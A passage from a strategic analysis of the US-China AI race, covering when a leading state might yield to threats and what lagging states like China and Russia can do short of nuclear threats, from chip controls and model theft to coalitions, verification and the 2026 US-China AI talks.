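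In the earlier bargaining example, the leader should hold firm as long as it puts the risk of war below about 15%. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is serious, and a 25% chance of war with a serious rival, the total risk is 7.5% and it holds firm. It would yield only if it became at least 60% sure that its rival was serious, or if the crisis grew so tense that the chance of war with a serious rival reached 50%. The lagging state can raise that chance by putting its forces on alert, but this makes the crisis more dangerous for itself too.

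Making AI harder to attack would also make the leader less willing to yield. The RAND analysis that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that development doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites. A government that expected most of its computing power to survive could worry less about threats of sabotage. Mueller points out that the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively.

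Domestic politics would probably push an American president towards refusing. Giving way would require several large companies to stop profitable work, and the government has only limited influence over them. Mueller expects them to resist even the much smaller sacrifices needed for better security. Some of their leaders have presented their work as part of the rivalry; Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A president who had promised to win would also have to explain why work had stopped at a foreign government's demand.

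China's government has more central control over its AI developers, so it could stop them more easily if China were ahead. But it might find a public surrender to Washington just as humiliating, and it would be harder for outsiders to check that the work had stopped.

The leader could respond to the threat without shutting down its programme. It could offer talks, let inspectors see part of a project, or delay one especially alarming step and explain the delay as a safety measure. It would give up little by making these concessions, and they might satisfy a lagging state that mainly feared an accident. They would do much less to reassure a government that expected the leader to dominate it after the crisis.

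The leading state might also yield and later regret it. Mueller observes that leaders dislike rigid commitments, and that in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out their threats. If the leading state later decided that the threat it yielded to was empty, it would probably be less likely to yield to the next one. The lagging state therefore has a reason to save its most serious threat for when it matters most, but it may recognise that moment too late.

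### Russia

Russia has the world's largest stock of available nuclear warheads but little prospect of leading in AI. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". He added that nobody should have a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its knowledge if it led. Since then, the United States and China have moved far ahead. Russia has more reason than China to fear permanent decline, since it can't expect to win the race or catch up soon afterwards.

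Russia's published nuclear doctrine doesn't treat a rival's AI research as grounds for nuclear use. The version Putin approved in November 2024 allows a nuclear response to conventional aggression that critically threatens Russia's sovereignty or territorial integrity, and to attacks on important facilities that would disrupt its ability to retaliate. A large training run in Texas meets neither condition, though an AI-assisted cyberattack on Russian nuclear command systems might well qualify.

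Russia would also struggle to achieve anything by stopping the leader. Both the United States and China are developing advanced AI, so to prevent AGI Russia would have to stop two nuclear-armed countries, one of them its most important partner. If it had a 30% chance of stopping each, and the outcomes were independent, it would have a 9% chance of stopping both. Stopping only the American programme would leave China in the lead and probably make Russia more dependent on it. A delay would also be worth less to Russia than to China, because Russia is less able to use the time to catch up.

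The war in Ukraine is the best recent evidence of how Russia makes nuclear threats. Putin raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces in February 2022, and Russian officials then repeatedly warned of escalation. Western governments still sent tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. But the warnings had some effect. Western governments supplied many of these weapons late and in stages, and did not send their own armies to fight. A threat over AI might likewise make the leader more cautious without persuading it to stop.

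Russia would have more to gain from a narrower demand about the security of its nuclear forces, such as limits on missile defences or a promise not to interfere with its command systems. Such a demand would be easier to state than a ban on AGI, and the leader could meet it without giving up its AI industry. Russia would also have a stronger reason to carry out the threat, because its survival would depend directly on its nuclear forces.

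If Moscow could not get such limits, it might automate more of its nuclear system. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and Russia has a precedent in the Soviet "Dead Hand". Russia could do this without the leader's agreement, even if it did not expect to win the AI race. Other countries' safety would then depend more heavily on whether Russian sensors and software could tell a real attack from a false alarm.

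## What a lagging state can do short of nuclear threats

Besides sabotaging AI projects, a state that is falling behind can try to catch up, slow the leader down, make itself harder to hurt, find partners or bargain. Several of these options stop working once the leader is far enough ahead, so a government that spends years on the wrong one may be left with only threats.

### Catching up

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that by the end of 2025 China would have about 4.6 million AI chips and the United States 14.3 million. It argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to keep up. The largest American training runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, equal to 2% of China's total, and a run of a million chips would take 22%. CSIS expects that a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030, and pooling China's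 chips would then no longer be enough. In practice, pooling would fall short sooner, since many of China's chips are weaker than American ones and businesses need them for other work.

Pooling chips is fairly quick and unlikely to provoke a war, but it gives saboteurs a bigger target. CSIS suggests China could hide a large cluster at an aluminium smelter or industrial park, where heavy power use would look normal. A rival that discovered such a cluster would probably assume the worst about its purpose.

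Building better chips at home takes much longer. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, a leading Chinese chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work. CSIS warns against assuming that China will follow the American route. China came to dominate electric cars without mastering petrol engines, and it might likewise find algorithms that need far fewer chips. Anthropic answers this kind of argument by saying that finding better algorithms takes many experiments, which also need chips. If the leader learns the new method too, both sides' chips go further and the ratio between them stays the same.

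A cheaper option is to copy the leader's models through distillation, in which a developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts, and CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) describes it as one way around their shortage of computing power. But distillation requires access to the model, so it would fail against a leader that stopped releasing its best systems.

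Stealing model weights gives the thief the whole model at once, and governments usually respond to espionage with arrests, expulsions and sanctions rather than force. Theft may be the only way a lagging state could catch up within weeks to a leader years ahead.

States other than China can take a legal shortcut by downloading open models, many of them Chinese, but this option may not last. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models private, and the Trivium China Podcast reports that Beijing is moving to restrict the spread of the country's open models abroad.

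### Why a stolen model may not be enough

If China stole the best American model, both countries could use the same AI researcher, but the United States could run many more copies of it and give them more computing time for experiments. One study that Anthropic cites estimates that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Research wouldn't necessarily go 11 times as fast, because extra copies may duplicate one another's work. If the speed of research rises with computing power C as C^α, the leader is faster by a factor of 11^α. The values of α below are only illustrations.

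| α | Leader's research speed, compared with the lagging state's | Leader's new lead six months after the theft |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 times | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times | 14 months |
| 1 | 11 times | 5 years |

The last column gives the time the lagging state would need to make the same progress at its own speed. Even in the middle case, it would have to steal a new model every few months to stay close, and the leader would try harder to stop it each time.

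A shortage of chips also limits what a state can do with a finished model. Chips that are running the model for engineers, hackers or military planners can't help train the next one. A state with few chips has to choose between using AI now and improving it, while the leader can do more of both.

### Controls on chips, technology and minerals

The leader has so far used export controls more than the states behind it have. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese companies had got around the limits by renting chips abroad. Anthropic cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres.

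BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs American export controls, announced a rule that month to close this route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is the computing power of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, under 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

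Such controls take months or years to matter, because chips that a rival already has keep running. They can also strengthen the motive for threats, because a government that can't buy or rent the chips it needs has fewer peaceful ways to catch up. Anthropic hopes that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and imagines that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression. Such an advantage may deter ordinary aggression, but in Fearon's and Powell's models, a large lead that a rival can see coming makes preventive war tempting.

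China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use such models through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Exporters had to register some transfers immediately, while the public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

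Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the outright bans, which cover, among other things, the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that the draft is part of routine management and isn't aimed at any particular country. The draft would probably do little to slow the United States, which leads in most of what the list covers. It would mainly keep China's own advances from leaking and give Beijing some influence over countries that depend on Chinese models.

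Minerals give China more influence over the leader. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House was still working to restore shipments to levels it considered appropriate. A mineral cut-off can hurt manufacturers within weeks if they hold small stocks, and it is much less likely than a missile strike to start a war. However, China loses the sales, and each cut-off encourages other countries to open mines and refineries. Like the chip controls, a cut-off can't switch off a data centre that is already running.

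### Pressure over Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. China, which claims Taiwan as its territory, could try to interrupt chip production by inspecting ships bound for the island, blockading it or invading. Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel, and its factories rely on foreign chemicals and spare parts, so a blockade could stop production without an attack on the factories.

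Stopping chip production would limit the leader's future computing power more than its current power, since it would keep the chips it already has. Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, while the lagging state has 10 and adds 4. After two years the leader would have 300 and the lagging state 18, a ratio of about 17 to 1. If a blockade cut off all of the leader's new chips and none of the lagging state's, the leader would still have 100 units to the lagging state's 18, more than five times as much. In practice China would also lose some supply, because TSMC makes the H200s it can buy legally. If the leader were already close to automating its research, it might well get there with the chips it had.

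A blockade of Taiwan would do enormous harm to everyone else, since cars, phones and hospital equipment also depend on Taiwanese chips. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it might fight to break a blockade, especially if its lead in AI were at stake. That would put two nuclear powers in a standoff at sea.

China's leverage over the leader's chip supply is shrinking, which adds to the danger. TSMC has started making advanced chips in Arizona, and each new factory outside Taiwan weakens that leverage further. A Chinese government that thought it would need the leverage one day would have a reason to use it before it disappeared. A state whose military lead is shrinking has the same kind of reason to attack early, though here China would be losing the option of an effective blockade.

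### Protecting itself

A lagging state could instead make sure that the leader can't use AI to conquer it. More nuclear warheads would help, but hiding them better would usually help more. If China expanded from about 620 warheads to 1,000, an attack that neutralised 99% of them would leave ten instead of six. If it kept 620 but hid them well enough that the attack neutralised only 95%, 31 would survive.

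Dispersing trucks and sending submarines to sea can take days or weeks, whereas building new missile fields and submarines takes years. A rival can also more easily mistake expansion for preparation to attack, and no law prevents either side from responding with more weapons. China has never accepted limits on the size of its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Even so, a force that can survive an attack is likely to remain useful against a leader far ahead longer than most alternatives would, for the reasons Fearon gives.

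Cyber defence is harder for a lagging state. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average in 2025. A state without such a model has to wait for one, while attackers who have it can search that state's networks for flaws. If the state's own models are six months behind and repairs take another two months, it could be exposed for eight months. Fixes to widely used software protect everyone who installs them, including the leader's rivals, but nobody abroad will repair a Chinese or Russian military network. Disconnecting the most important systems is a cruder defence that doesn't depend on having the best AI.

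Armed forces can also benefit considerably from AI that isn't the best. Anthropic says that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. A crude way to illustrate this is to multiply a model's quality by the share of military units that use it. A model scoring 100 that reaches 20% of units gives 20, while one scoring 70 that reaches half of them gives 35.

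Wide adoption will not help much if the leader has a capability that the lagging state's AI can't provide at all. For example, ten thousand adequate drones don't protect a submarine that the leader's sensors can track. Second-best AI is therefore more useful for increasing an invader's losses than for guarding against an unexpected weapon, and it works better as a complement to a secure nuclear force than as a substitute.

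### Joining others

A weaker state can ally with a stronger one. An ally of the leading AI state might get access to its models and a promise of protection, but would then depend on the leader's goodwill. China and Russia could combine Chinese AI with Russian nuclear weapons, though neither would readily let the other control its security.

Countries that can't build frontier models alone could also pool money, researchers and chips in a shared project. This would take years, and ten countries with 20,000 chips each would have only 200,000. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that even a multinational project that excluded China might reassure Chinese leaders a little if they expected America's partners to restrain Washington.

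Coalitions of middle powers, countries with some influence but no chance of winning the race, might do more by applying pressure. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) proposes a coalition whose members would act without waiting for the United States or China to agree. They would restrict their own AI development and use their combined economic weight against states that kept pursuing superintelligence. As more countries joined, the pressure on the rest would grow, until even a superpower might prefer to join.

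The early stage of building a coalition is the hardest. Suppose a superpower values its programme at 10 and loses 2 for every tenth of its trade that the coalition cuts off. If the coalition accounts for 30% of its trade, the superpower loses 6 and carries on. At 60% it loses 12, more than the programme is worth to it, and should stop. The founding members would have to bear their own losses and any retaliation during the long period when the coalition was too small to change the superpower's decision.

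Middle powers have leverage out of proportion to their size. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But the Netherlands and South Korea both rely on American protection, so they seem unlikely to cut off the United States. Their leverage would also fade if the leader's AI learned to design substitutes, so a coalition that formed late might have little left to withhold.

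### Sharing benefits and setting limits

A leader could offer other states money, medicines or access to its models in return for accepting its lead. Mueller observes that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour. Such rewards give the lagging state a reason not to attack, since it would lose future benefits. But the leader could stop providing them once it no longer feared an attack. The lagging state should therefore prefer benefits that are hard to take back, such as chips on its own soil or a trained workforce, to a yearly payment. Mueller also cautions that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack.

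Limits on AI development would directly address the speed of the leader's advance, but their form matters to the state behind. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead. If both sides agree to work at half speed, the lead stays the same size and takes twice as long to make up. If they agree on a ceiling that neither may pass, the leader stops when it reaches that level and the follower catches up a year later. A lagging state should therefore prefer a ceiling. The leader would be giving up its lead, so it would probably accept one only if it feared war, or its own AI, more than it valued staying ahead.

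Either agreement would need inspection. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Competition and Collusion*, another chapter in the collection, argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Inspectors would struggle to tell military AI from civilian AI, because the same model can plan deliveries or coordinate drones. AI is also so widespread in the economy and the armed forces that a thorough inspection would expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Nuclear energy, by contrast, occupies what they call a narrow niche, so an inspector who visits a reactor learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft. They therefore reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

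Two states could both want an agreement and still fail to reach one because inspections would expose too many secrets. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 20 to each state, and that each will trust the other only if inspectors would catch cheating at least half the time. If inspections that good expose secrets worth 5, as they might at a reactor, both states gain from the agreement. If they expose secrets worth 30, neither state will sign, even if their governments are friendly.

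This argument is strongest against rules about what AI may do. Rules about how much computing power a developer may use are easier to check, since inspectors could count chips and measure electricity without reading any code. However, such a cap loosens as algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the largest permitted training run would achieve 27 times as much after three years. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, which would require them to agree on how fast algorithms were improving.

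### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI itself. A cartel of leading states and companies would set common standards for military AI. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special hardware or isolated networks, and keep a record of their reasoning that people could check. Members would audit one another and make compliance a condition of receiving military AI or security guarantees. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as access to government contracts.

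Rockets are a precedent for military and civilian versions of a technology becoming easier to tell apart. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet nuclear missiles looked much like space launchers. Over the next decade, both countries put missiles in hardened silos to protect them, while space agencies kept liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. Nobody made those choices for arms control, but they let outsiders see the difference between missiles and launchers.

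The proposal would help states judge how much AI their rivals' armies use, but it seems less useful against a decisive lead. A state could cheat by leaving the watermark off, and the most worrying project, an AI system that automates research, might look entirely civilian until someone used its discoveries for war. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that no major power will get far ahead of the others and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. If those assumptions hold, a lagging state has less reason to panic. A state that did fall far behind might end up outside the cartel, subject to stricter rules than the members set for themselves.

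### Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two agreements on AI. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with a round in November, and open a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Wu, the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

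Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the pledge. The two governments had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new pledge will work.

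An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis. If one country's AI agent broke into the other's power grid by mistake, officials could say it was a mistake before anyone retaliated. The channel would be cheap and quick to set up, and it would still help if one side were far ahead. But these agreements don't limit how powerful either country's AI may become or give the lagging state a share of the results.

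Wider agreements are no stronger. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States and China did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). This is a proposal for negotiations, and the two countries that matter most disagree about it. In Shenzhen Trump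 opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

History gives little reason to expect a binding treaty soon. *The Path of Most Resistance* (Dumbacher, 2025) compares AGI with earlier information technologies. Governments have coordinated the use of radio frequencies through an international body set up in 1865, but UN expert groups on cyberattacks have produced only non-binding rules, and no agreement has restricted automation. Dumbacher expects norms and regulations for AGI rather than arms control. The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect, because frontier AI, unlike a computer virus, depends on large numbers of chips from a few suppliers.

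### Which options reduce the pressure to make threats

No option is fast, cheap and safe, and still useful against a leader that is far ahead. The entries below are rough judgements.

| Option | How fast it works | Main cost | Risk of escalation | Against a leader far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or stealing models | Weeks to months | Tighter security and sanctions in reply | Low to moderate | Helps only with enough chips |
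| Export controls on chips or minerals | Months to years | Lost trade, new suppliers elsewhere | Moderate | Weak |
| Pressure over Taiwan | Months | A global economic crisis | Very high | Weak |
| Hiding nuclear forces better | Days to years | Money, some risk of accidents | Low to moderate | Probably good |
| Cyber defence and good-enough military AI | Months to years | Money, chips taken from research | Low | Partial |
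| Coalition of middle powers | Years | Lost trade, retaliation | Moderate | Weak unless it forms early |
| Verified limits on training | Years | Exposed secrets, slower growth | Low | Only if the leader agrees |

A lagging state is most tempted to make threats when it expects to lose a great deal suddenly. Hidden nuclear forces reduce this temptation most directly because they limit how much the state can lose, and it can start work on them without anyone's permission. A limit on AI training would help by keeping the leader's advantage from growing, but only while both sides trusted the inspections. Catching up would remove the motive for threats, though a state that relies on stolen models may fall behind again if the leader improves its security.

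Some of these measures undermine each other. For example, hiding computing clusters makes a country harder to attack, but it also makes an agreement on AI training harder to verify. Mueller recommends starting with measures that protect a state without alarming others, such as more resilient infrastructure and a better ability to trace secret attacks.

Controls on minerals or technology mostly give the lagging state more time. It remains as vulnerable as before unless it uses that time to protect itself or reach an agreement. Pressure over Taiwan is the option most likely to cause the war the lagging state wanted to avoid. A government that began a blockade as an alternative to nuclear threats might soon have to make such threats to keep the American navy from breaking the blockade.
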